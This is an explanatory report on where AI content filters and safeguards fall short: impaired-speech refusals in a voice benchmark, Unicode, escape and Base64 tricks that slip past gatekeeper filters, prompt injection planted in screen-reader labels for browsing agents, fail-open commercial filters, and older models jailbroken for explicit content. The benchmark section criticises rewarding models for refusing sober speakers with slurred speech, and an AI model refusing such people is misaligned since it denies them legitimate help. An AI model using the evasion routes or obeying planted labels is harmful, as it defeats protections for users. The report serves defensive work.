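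VoxSafeBench also rewards behaviour that could harm people with impaired speech. It treats a slurred voice as a sign that the speaker may be drunk, and scores models on whether they withhold help with tasks such as driving. Gemini 3 Pro did best, declining 55.8% of the English requests and adding a warning to another 15.0%. A sober driver with cerebral palsy asking for directions home might be told to take a taxi, and the benchmark would count that as a success. Developers should include speakers with impairments in their tests before they train models to respond to slurred speech, because otherwise a better safety score could mean more unjustified refusals.

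Suitable recordings will be hard to collect. Only half of the 52 contributors to RedVox agreed to the public release of their recordings, and 61.5% of those who answered a questionnaire were uncomfortable with releasing harmful content in their own voice. Many feared being identified and associated with the words. A person with an unusual voice would be easier to recognise, so they might have more reason to refuse.

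## Encoded text, unusual characters and labels written for screen readers

A filter that checks a transcript can miss a request that a speech model interprets correctly from the recording. Typed text has a similar problem, because computers can store the same word in several ways, and a filter and a model may handle some of them differently.

Most software represents text with Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. Some characters can be represented in more than one way. The é in "héllo" can be a single code point, or an ordinary e followed by a code point for the accent, and readers see no difference. Web pages can also use escapes, which are short codes that stand for a character. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, describes a page and its style sheet that use different escapes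 for the é in "héllo". The browser has to recognise that both mean the same word.

Programs differ in whether they decode escaped characters. In one of W3C's examples, someone searches a file for a French word in which the ç was typed as an escape code. A plain text editor doesn't decode the escape, so it finds nothing, but a browser does and finds the word. A filter may likewise miss an escaped word that the model behind it can read.

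The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, described the security consequences in a 2014 draft of its *Unicode Security Considerations*. Many systems use a "gatekeeper" to check incoming text, and later components treat whatever it lets through as safe. But the gatekeeper may block one piece of text as unsafe and let through another that a later component treats as identical. The Consortium has not maintained this guidance since 2014, and its *Stabilized Technical Report* notice warns that parts may conflict with newer standards.

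The gatekeeper problem is harder to solve with language models than in ordinary software, where programmers choose which conversions happen after the check and can list them. A language model picks up notations in pretraining, so nobody has a list of the conversions it can make.

### Converting text to a standard form

Normalisation means converting an input to one standard form before checking it. W3C's draft sets out five steps for deciding whether two pieces of text match: convert both to Unicode, expand the escapes, apply whichever normalisation suits the purpose, make any adjustments the application needs, and compare. A chat service can adapt these steps to check a message:

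1. Decode the message into Unicode and replace escapes with the characters they stand for.
2. Standardise the characters, so that both versions of é become the same one.
3. Extract the text from any attached files and put it through the same two steps.
4. Give the result to the filter.

With "héllo", the first two steps work like this:

| How the word arrives | After decoding | After standardising |
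|---|---|---|
| h, é, l, l, o | h, é, l, l, o | h, é, l, l, o |
| h, e, accent, l, l, o | h, e, accent, l, l, o | h, é, l, l, o |
| h, escape for é, l, l, o | h, é, l, l, o | h, é, l, l, o |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms for the second step. NFC and NFD merge only different representations of the same character, such as the two versions of é. The stronger forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace characters such as superscripts and fractions with plain equivalents. This helps a filter recognise more variants but can change the meaning. In an example from W3C, 8½ becomes 81/2, which would matter in a question about a dose of medicine. The Consortium warns that the stronger forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

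Small mistakes can undo the benefit of normalisation. Joining two pieces of normalised text may produce text that is not normalised, so a service that builds a prompt from several messages or files should normalise the finished prompt. A filter with an older version of Unicode may also leave recently added characters in a form that newer software would change. The Consortium's 2014 draft advises programmers never to delete characters they cannot convert, because deletion can join text that was separate. It recommends using a special replacement character instead.

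Normalisation does not merge characters that look alike but belong to different alphabets. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a separate method for these, which makes a temporary copy of each piece of text, removes the invisible characters, replaces the rest with standard look-alikes and compares the copies. But the Consortium says that Latin and Cyrillic letters overlap so much that one test based on this method will probably flag many legitimate words in both alphabets. A filter that blocked every such match would reject much ordinary Russian and English.

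The Consortium wrote these security rules for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, where a system can forbid unusual characters without much loss. It states that the rules do not restrict general text. A developer can use the methods in a chat filter, but the guidance does not specify which characters a chat message may contain.

The developer also has to decide which version of the text the model receives. If the filter checks a heavily normalised copy and the model gets the original, they are again working from different text. If both get the copy, the model may misread an ordinary question. A reasonable compromise is to give the model text in NFC and have the filter check both that text and a more heavily normalised copy. The extra check needs more computing and will add some false alarms.

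All four Unicode normalisation forms leave text unchanged if it contains only unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation, so a developer who tested normalisation only on English would probably overlook the damage it can do.

### Invisible characters in ordinary spelling

Some code points are invisible. The zero-width non-joiner stops two neighbouring letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner produces a connected or combined shape. An attacker can use invisible characters to make text look different to a filter, so a developer might want to delete them all. But several languages need them for correct spelling, as these examples from W3C and the Consortium show:

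| Language | With the invisible character | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | "bodies" | "alone" |
| Persian | "a letter" | "names of" |
| Malayalam | "eyewitness", spelled correctly | An incorrect spelling |
| Sinhala | "Sri Lanka", written correctly | "Sri" takes an unacceptable shape |

A filter that deletes the non-joiner would make the Persian words for "bodies" and "alone" identical. A capable language model could usually work out from the rest of the sentence which word the writer meant, but a list of forbidden words can't use that context, and a small guard model trained on little Persian might also struggle. If the service passes the altered text to the main model, someone who asks for help with a job application in Persian could get back a version with misspellings that the service introduced.

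Other invisible characters have ordinary uses too. W3C mentions one that marks word boundaries in Thai, which is written without spaces between words, and others that keep text in the right order when a writer mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English. Many emoji, including some family groups, consist of several emoji held together by invisible joiners.

The Consortium recommends allowing joiners and non-joiners in identifiers only where the script needs them. Persian needs a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect. Many Indic scripts need a joiner or non-joiner after a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. Software can check for these patterns with little computation because the characters are rare.

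The rule is too loose for Tamil, which uses a joining character in only one specific case. Most of the Tamil sequences it permits look the same with or without the character. The Consortium suggests that developers who know the script adopt tighter limits. Its default list of characters for secure identifiers has excluded both joiners since version 15.0 of the standard, so developers who want to allow them have to add them. A chat filter that used the default list would therefore exclude correctly written Persian and Sinhala.

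The Consortium's method for finding look-alike text deletes invisible characters only from a temporary copy, which the Consortium says is not for display. A chat filter can do the same. If the copy looks harmful but the original does not, the service could send both to a more capable filter instead of refusing at once.

### Training a filter to recognise many forms

No developer can write a conversion step for every notation a model has learned. Anthropic instead trains filters on examples in many forms. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated examples of each kind, and the researchers varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods, sometimes in combination. A translated request normally keeps its original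 label, so the filter can learn that translating a harmful request does not make it harmless.

The list of permitted content, which includes high-school chemistry, helps the filters avoid blocking harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In an automated test with new jailbreak attempts, a model refused over 95% with the filters and 14% without them. The filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

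That version is now mainly of historical interest. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that it could miss harm because it checked the request and the answer with separate filters. An answer that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful when read with the request. They replaced the two filters with one that checks both together, then reduced the computation it needs in two stages.

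Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a serious weakness when a single method worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
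|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 13 in about 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150 | 2 in about 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in about 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a filter together | 3.5 | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the version the researchers consider ready for general use. They tried it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, this version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

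A probe suits the gatekeeper problem because it works from the main model's own activations, so the model has already done any decoding by the time the probe checks a request. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the filter at 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 attack conversations, the two tended to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either alone. The combination also helps because a probe was more likely than the separate filters to flag harmless scientific requests. But the probe may miss harmful requests in less-supported languages, where Aziz and colleagues found weaker signals of harm in other models.

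The evidence that the newest system is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the oldest one, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rounds of testing also differed in other ways, including the rewards and some of the questions. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest system. The paid testers also found none against the version with a small and a larger filter, but outside experts later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

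Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so by that measure the drop is a little under a third. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper defines it as the share of all requests refused, so it may include some harmful ones. The figure is still low, at about one request in 2,000, though it is an average, and the rate could be much higher in a particular language or format.

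Disguising a request also makes the model worse at answering it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32.3% with another. Because the two results differ, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Labels written for screen readers

Some text on a web page is there mainly for people who cannot see the page, and most sighted visitors never see it. In an example from W3C's draft, a picture of Shakespeare has the description "William Shakespeare" in the page's code. A screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display, gives this description to a blind visitor. Web developers add similar labels to buttons that show only an icon, such as "Search" for a magnifying glass.

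W3C classifies the description as content for human readers, even though it sits inside the markup, the code that structures a page. A program that extracts text by discarding all the markup would therefore lose the description. If the filter checks only the extracted text but the model receives the whole page, the model will read descriptions that the filter never checked.

AI agents that browse the web often use these labels too. Browsers assemble a page's headings, links, buttons and labels into an outline for screen readers, called the accessibility tree. An agent can use this outline to find the right button without interpreting a picture of the page, so good labels help both blind people and agents. But anyone who controls part of a page could plant instructions in its labels, and an agent might follow them without its user seeing them.

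Normalisation does little to prevent this, because the planted text may be ordinary English. The agent has to distinguish what its user asked for from what someone else wrote on a page. Anthropic's results with Constitutional Classifiers do not show how well an agent would do this, since the testers were trying to get information about weapons for themselves.

A developer could hide the labels from the agent or cut off long ones. Screen readers would still work, but an agent helping a blind person might no longer be able to describe a picture or find a button that has only an icon. A length limit would most affect detailed descriptions of charts and diagrams, which can be a blind reader's only way to get the information. Website owners could do more harm by removing the labels from their pages, because screen readers would lose them too.

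A filter could instead look for labels that contain instructions, but many legitimate labels do too, such as "Skip to main content" and "Press Enter to search". Developers should therefore test such a filter on a large sample of ordinary accessible pages and report how many useful labels it removes.

Comparing a label with the visible page works better for buttons with text than for images. If a button shows the word "Pay" and its label describes something else, the agent has good reason to stop. An image description often has no visible text to match. A model could compare the description with the picture, but a useful description may include something the picture alone does not show, such as the name of a place.

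Defences that limit the agent's actions harm accessibility less because they leave the labels complete. Developers can train an agent to treat everything on a page as information and follow instructions only from its user. This training may sometimes fail, so the agent should also ask for approval before it spends money, sends a message or shares personal details.

The request for approval has to be accessible too. A blind user cannot judge a screenshot captioned "Does this look right?" A short text that names the action, the recipient and the amount works with a screen reader, and it also makes a sighted user more likely to notice when the agent is about to do something they didn't ask for.

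## What commercial content filters leave unchecked

Many organisations that run a chatbot use a content filter from a large technology company, and the company's documentation may be their only evidence of which channels the filter checks. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer filters that check text and images. OpenAI and Google state that theirs do not check audio, while Microsoft has made conflicting statements about whether its filter does. Microsoft and Google also let requests through unchecked when their filters break down.

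### What the suppliers state

Microsoft filters requests to, and answers from, the models it sells through Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI has a free moderation service that scores content for categories such as hate and self-harm, and developers decide what to do with the scores. Google sells Model Armor, which also checks for jailbreaks and private data, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Amazon Web Services sells Bedrock Guardrails in two tiers, Classic and Standard, and lists the languages each supports in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

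The table reflects Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 and OpenAI's and Google's from autumn 2026. The AWS entries draw partly on announcements from 2025.

| Supplier | Languages | Media | Other stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Eight tested: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish; quality may vary in others | Text and images; statements on audio conflict | Categories that customers define themselves work well only in English |
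| OpenAI | None named in its guide | Text and images, not audio | Seven of the 13 harm categories apply only to text |
| Google Cloud | Nine tested: Microsoft's eight and Korean; quality may vary in others | Text, documents and some images, not audio or video | Does not decode Base64 and similar encodings; checks each message without the earlier conversation |
| AWS | Classic: English, French and Spanish. Standard: more than 60 | Text and images | Only Standard covers harmful content inside code |

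Some of this coverage is new. AWS extended the Standard tier of Bedrock Guardrails to code in November 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025), and Model Armor began checking images in June 2026 (Google Cloud, *Model Armor release notes*). Model Armor still does not decode Base64, which GPT-4 could already read in 2023.

### Accepted, tested and measured

A filter accepts a language if it returns a result for text in that language, but this is weak evidence of protection because the filter may also return a result for gibberish. Testing by the supplier is stronger evidence because someone has looked at the results, though the supplier chose the pass mark. A buyer needs published error rates to know how much harmful text the filter misses and how much harmless text it blocks.

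Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, a catalogue entry for the service behind its filter, advertises support for more than 100 languages. The company's technical documentation lists only the eight in the table as specifically trained and tested. According to a Microsoft blog post, the company trained the model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support eight.

AWS classes some of the Standard tier's languages as "optimized and supported", including Arabic and Vietnamese, and others as only "supported", including Amharic, Urdu and Welsh. The labels imply a difference in quality but don't indicate its size. The difference could be large, since *AfriGuard* found that Google's ShieldGemma did little better than guessing in African languages.

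None of the four suppliers' language lists includes an error rate for each language. One filter tested in Spanish might miss 5% of harmful requests and another 40%, and a buyer could not tell which was better. Customers who ask about a tested language may not get figures either. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer asked whether the filter was stricter in French and was told, without figures, that it might be. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, which is reasonable for a bank but hard for a small charity that serves Khmer speakers.

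### Settings that remove a language

A customer may also lose filtering in a tested language by choosing the wrong setting. When AWS introduced its tiers in June 2025, the default was Classic (AWS, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). A customer who kept the default for a Portuguese service would have had a filter meant for English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier covers far more languages but requires cross-region inference (AWS, *GuardrailTopicsTierConfig*), which lets AWS process a request outside the region that received it, an arrangement some hospitals and public bodies cannot accept.

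Google's customers face a similar choice. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists eight countries, including Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, where Model Armor cannot detect multiple languages if the customer requires data to stay in the country. An earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation stated that the harm and jailbreak filters then support only English. A Japanese clinic that keeps its data in Japan could therefore have an English-only filter, even though Google has tested Model Armor in Japanese. In South Korea, the same requirement leaves only the filter for private data, so Model Armor doesn't check for harm in any language. Since August 2026, customers have been able to lift the requirement for data in use, which restores the filters but somewhat reduces privacy.

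Until February 2026, Model Armor also skipped a request if the software detected a different language from the one the customer had specified. An app set to English would have sent a Spanish speaker's messages to the model unchecked. Google Cloud changed the filter to check these requests using the customer's specified language, but a filter set to English may still misclassify Spanish messages.

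Setting names can also mislead. Microsoft's filter blocks content at or above a chosen severity, so "Low" blocks the most and "High" blocks only the most severe content. But in June 2026, Microsoft described "High" as the most restrictive setting and "Low" as the least. A developer who trusted that description could pick the weakest protection by mistake.

### Audio and images

The conflict in Microsoft's statements about audio matters more for some models than for others. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* said the filter did not cover requests and answers "processed by the audio models such as Whisper". Whisper only transcribes or translates speech. If the exclusion covers only models like Whisper, a voice service loses little protection, because the filter can check the transcript when it reaches a chat model.

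But Microsoft had stated the same exclusion in its November 2025 guide to audio models, which also covered the real-time version of GPT-4o. That model listens and replies in speech, so on this reading the filter would miss the whole conversation. In June 2026 Microsoft published default filter settings for audio models, covering hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and exempted only Whisper. This suggests that Microsoft does filter its conversational voice models, but its overview of guardrails from the same month still excluded "audio models such as Whisper". A developer can settle the matter with a spoken test request, since the test Microsoft provides uses typed text.

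Developers can fill the gap by transcribing speech and checking the text. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes how the program, which relays requests between an app and a model, checks each turn's transcript before the model replies. This check depends on an accurate transcript. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes GPT-realtime-2 speaking off-topic nonsense that never appeared in the logged transcript. This is a single report, but a filter that read only the transcript would have missed that speech.

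Image checks have gaps as well. If a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI's service returns a score of 0 for every text-only category, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. A developer could easily take that for a clean result. The service also returns a list of the input types behind each score, which distinguishes "found nothing" from "did not look". (For child abuse images, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier.)

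Model Armor does not support requests that combine text with an image, such as when a blind user photographs a letter and asks what it says. The developer would have to submit the photograph and the question separately, and each part of a harmful request might look harmless on its own.

### When the filter is down or too slow

If Microsoft's content filter is down or cannot finish in time, Microsoft states, "your request still completes without content filtering". The reply arrives with the code 200, which normally means success. To detect that the reply was not filtered, the developer's software has to check the filter results field for an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft recommends this check, but an app that looks only at the success code will show the answer as usual.

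Google's platform for running its Gemini models also skips the Model Armor check and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Customers have to turn on logging to see the results of the checks. If they attach their own Model Armor settings to a request, the platform ignores its built-in safety filters for that request, so in an outage the model's safety training may be the only protection left. If the settings file is missing, however, the platform rejects the request.

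OpenAI lets developers decide what to do when moderation fails. When a developer requests moderation scores along with an answer, the model writes the answer regardless, and the developer may receive an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops if that happens, so an application that uses it will fail closed.

Other companies' software can change the outcome again, so two chatbots with the same filter may respond to the same fault in opposite ways. LiteLLM blocks a request by default if Model Armor cannot scan an attachment, but one setting lets the attachment through unscanned. Kong's API management software used to ignore any Model Armor result of a type it did not recognise, but it now blocks the request, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*.

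A filter that works but takes time poses a milder version of the problem, because users dislike waiting. Microsoft (2023) introduced a mode that shows the answer while the filter is still checking it, and warned that users might see some harmful text first. Microsoft initially restricted the mode to approved customers but now offers it to all. An app can delete text from the screen once the filter flags it, but a screen reader may already have read it aloud.

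### The cost of failing open or closed

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and its filter times out on 0.1% of them. The service lets those 10,000 requests through unchecked if it fails open and blocks them if it fails closed.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, those 10,000 include 10 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Failing closed therefore makes sense only if letting one harmful request reach the model does more damage than turning away 999 harmless ones. The model may also refuse the harmful request on its own, which strengthens the case for failing open.

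The ten are also few compared with what the filter misses when it works. If it catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful requests, about 1,000 would get past it even with no timeouts. Failing open raises that to 1,009. Unless timeouts are much more common, the developer would gain more from a better filter than from failing closed.

This arithmetic assumes that timeouts happen at random. An attacker can resend a request, and if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of going unchecked, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts does is 63%, though account monitoring might detect the repetition. Some people's requests may also time out more often than others'. Google's release notes mention a translation process for requests that are not in English, and this extra step takes time. If those requests fail more often, people who write in other languages get less protection from a filter that fails open and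 less service from one that fails closed.

Failing closed is right where a single answer could contribute to many deaths, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, but a recipe chatbot that filters swearing can fail open. Many services can avoid the choice by retrying the check. If timeouts are independent, a second attempt leaves only about ten of the 10,000 requests unchecked, though retrying helps little during an outage. A service can also hold the answer until the filter recovers, or switch to a simpler filter.

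### Crisis and medical services

When a crisis line can't check a model's answer, an error message may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, while sending the answer unchecked may make things worse. The service should instead send a message that staff wrote in advance, with a helpline number, and pass the conversation to a person. This message needs no filter because no model wrote it. It should be available in every language the service accepts, and callers should hear it read aloud.

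A working filter can also block legitimate text about self-harm. Elhanafy (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum how an agent could recognise that a user intended self-harm and call a tool that offers help. According to the reply, customers cannot turn the platform's filter off completely, and it may block such a message before the model receives it. In another forum post, Müller (2025) reported that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of psychology sessions that clinicians have to document.

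Medical services need different rules for different tasks when a content filter fails. A clinician's transcript can reasonably fail open, because the words came from the consultation and the clinician will read them. The service should hold an answer about a dose until the filter has checked it. Microsoft recommends human review for any system that diagnoses patients or prescribes medicine. If a caller describes chest pain, the service should give the emergency number at once, whether or not the filter is working.

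### Estimating the harm

Suppliers' documentation can show that a filter has a gap, but not how often it leads to harm. That depends on how often the filter fails, how many harmful requests arrive through channels it does not cover, and how often the model refuses them anyway, and the documentation includes none of these figures. A missing audio filter may matter little for a model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests in speech, but much more for one that is easily jailbroken.

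A developer can partly estimate how much harmful content got through while a filter was down by saving the unchecked requests, running them through the filter once it works again and counting how many it flags. Sorting the counts by language and channel would show whether some users go unprotected more often than others. This method will miss whatever the filter cannot detect, so people who speak each language should also read a sample. Since the messages may be very private, the developer should delete them after the check and keep only the totals.

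## Older models and parallel entrances to the same system

A company's newest safeguards may not cover its older models, or a current model reached through a different product. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch found that Claude Opus 4.6 readily wrote sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Anthropic had released several newer models since launching Opus 4.6 in February, but it still sold Opus 4.6 through its API, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it through their cloud services.

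### Ten requests to Claude Opus 4.6

According to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), a French account of the tests, Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests for explicit content. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the model seldom refuses such requests. If it refused even a quarter of them, it would have only about a 6% chance of complying with all ten.

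An independent researcher in the UK had also found a method that took several messages, and it worked in five separate tests. Versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted that method. Begeek gives no results for the newer versions on the ten direct requests, so we can't compare old and new models on those requests.

Anthropic had said in July that it treats forbidden content as a spectrum from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes only increases monitoring for the mildest cases. It also said that sexual and romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations, and argued that a failure of this kind does not prove that safeguards fail similarly in more dangerous subjects such as hacking or biology.

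The 0.1% figure is weak evidence about Opus 4.6. Anthropic published it in 2025, before the model existed, and people who want explicit content may choose whichever model provides it. The argument about dangerous subjects is stronger, since Anthropic guards some of them with separate filters. But not every model has every filter. In a note to a graph published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests.

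The UK researcher worried most about teenagers. Anthropic's terms require users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 reported having used Claude. A teenager is unlikely to open a developer account, but might well use a companion app another firm has built on an old model. Colorado recently passed a law that requires operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and prevent explicit content when they know a user is a minor. The researcher had raised the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and by email, and reportedly received only automatic replies.

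### Why companies keep old models

Opus 4.6 was still heavily used. On one day in August, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent it about 1.17 million requests containing 46 billion tokens. That averages about 39,000 tokens per request, far more than an ordinary chat message, so much of the traffic probably came from coding tools and other software that handles long documents.

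Developers of such software have reasons to stay with a model that works. They have written prompts for it and checked its answers, and a newer model may format its output differently or refuse requests the old one accepted. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the output, speed and cost before switching. A voice service also has to check whether a new transcription model handles some accents or speech impairments worse than the old one.

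Price doesn't seem to explain the loyalty to Opus 4.6, which launched at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Dubach, 2026). The newer Opus 5.5 is cheaper, at $4 and $20.

Researchers also need old models to check earlier findings. Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini refused only 1% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. Under OpenAI's current schedule, other researchers can use the model to check that result until 14 January 2027.

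Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a model from March 2024 that many people valued for its emotional sensitivity and its habit of drifting into philosophy. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of claude.ai, and to API customers on request. The company cited the downsides of retirement for users and research, and its uncertainty about whether models have interests that matter. It did not promise to keep other models available, because each additional one adds roughly the same cost. Begeek lists Opus 3 among the models with the explicit-content weakness.

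OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews sometimes get only about two weeks. OpenAI can retire models sooner where safety or compliance requires it.

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
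| Whisper (transcription) | 26 August 2026 | 26 February 2027 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | Just under 3 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got half the usual notice for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason. A shutdown also doesn't always end access, since some developers may be able to keep using a model by paying for dedicated capacity.

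### Retiring, filtering or restricting an old model

Retiring a model with weak safeguards also takes it away from people who use it for harmless work, and the notice period delays the removal. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Opus 4.6 is 5 February 2027, more than five months after the reports of explicit content. Such a delay would be far too long for a weakness that could contribute to many deaths, which is presumably why OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice.

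A company can act sooner by putting its current content filter around the old model. This leaves the model's own answers unchanged, so most products built on it keep working. Probes, the cheapest filters, are harder to reuse because each works with only one model, so a company would have to train a new one for each old model it protects. Filters also add false alarms and complicate research. Someone who tests an old model through a new filter measures the two together, and cannot directly compare the result with one from before the filter existed.

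Restricting access suits old models that only a few people need. Anthropic limits access to Opus 3 in this way, though it does so to save money and says it will grant API access liberally. OpenAI restricts some newer models for safety. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, security professionals can apply for models that are more capable or refuse less. Approval is specific to the person or service, the model and the product. People without an employer to vouch for them may find such schemes hard to enter, even if their work is legitimate.

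Restrictions also depend on checking who someone is. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved organisations. The controls barred Anthropic from offering either model to foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

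For explicit content from Opus 4.6, a filter looks like the best of these options. Retiring the model suddenly would hurt its many ordinary users, and a filter could block most explicit stories without affecting people who use the model to write software.

### Grok on X and in its own app

A company can also leave a gap in its safeguards by changing one product but not another that runs on the same system. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

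On 9 January, Grok began answering image requests in posts on X with a notice that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. Non-paying users could still edit images in the separate Grok app and on its website. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Within days, the Guardian reported that the separate app still produced such images and that its journalists could post them on X.

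The first limit was a poor safeguard even on X, because paying for a subscription makes a user easier to identify but does not make a request acceptable. The second limit addressed the content, but only at the entrance that had attracted the most attention. It may have reduced the number of images people made on impulse in public replies, but it makes little difference to the woman in the photograph which app someone used.

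### Different checks in OpenAI's API and Codex

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the cybersecurity safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April 2026, when a filter flagged a request as high-risk, Codex sent it to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking, and displayed a notice to the user.

In the API, OpenAI instead monitors for suspicious activity. If a customer crosses certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend access to its strongest cybersecurity models, and the customer's software then receives an error. For organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it cannot check stored traffic for patterns.

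Who loses access depends on how the customer built its app. If the app sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. If it doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one person's behaviour could cut off every other user of a small firm's app, including people who never asked about security.

There are good reasons for some of these differences. OpenAI can show a notice in Codex because it controls the interface, but it does not control the interfaces of apps that other companies build on the API. Different mechanisms can also protect equally well. Failure rates for both channels, like those Anthropic published for claude.ai and its API, would show whether these do.

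In mid-2026, OpenAI described extra safety checks for requests about cybersecurity and biology, which it planned to extend from the API and Codex to ChatGPT. If an account sends many risky requests in Codex, the checks can also apply to its requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. This prevents someone from avoiding the checks by switching apps, but it may slow down harmless requests, because the checks can temporarily cover everything the account sends to the affected models.

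In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, whether it came through Anthropic's own products or another company's platform. This helps with monitoring but somewhat reduces privacy. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new protections for business customers that Anthropic considers equivalent to keeping no data.

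### Why a weaker model can be safer

An older, less capable model can be the weak point, as with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic also uses a less capable model as a safeguard, in the fallback from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, the fallback covered requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic told users whenever a fallback occurred. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called this arrangement "the core of why we have been able to release Fable".

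The reasoning depends on what a harmful answer would add to what someone can already do. Anyone could use Opus 4.8 directly, so passing a request to it gives an attacker little new. A person with a harmless question gets an answer where an ordinary filter would have refused. The loss in quality is usually modest. Vals AI, a company that tests models, rated Fable 5's overall performance only 5% above that of Opus 4.8, though Anthropic says the difference grows with longer and more complex tasks.

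A weaker model can be safer than a strong one even if it refuses less often. Suppose the strong model answers 1% of harmful requests and each answer causes 100 units of damage, while the weaker model answers 10% but each answer causes only 5 units. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the strong model would answer 10 and cause 1,000 units of damage, while the weaker model would answer 100 and cause 500 units.

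The result reverses if the damage per answer is the same for both models. This is roughly true of explicit stories, which an old model can write nearly as well as a new one. If each answer did 5 units of damage, the strong model's 10 answers would do 50 units in total and the weaker model's 100 answers would do 500. A weaker fallback model therefore makes sense for tasks such as designing a virus or breaking into a well-defended network, where the danger depends on rare skill. It gives no protection against hate speech, sexual images or fraudulent letters, so the fallback model has to refuse those requests as reliably as the first model.

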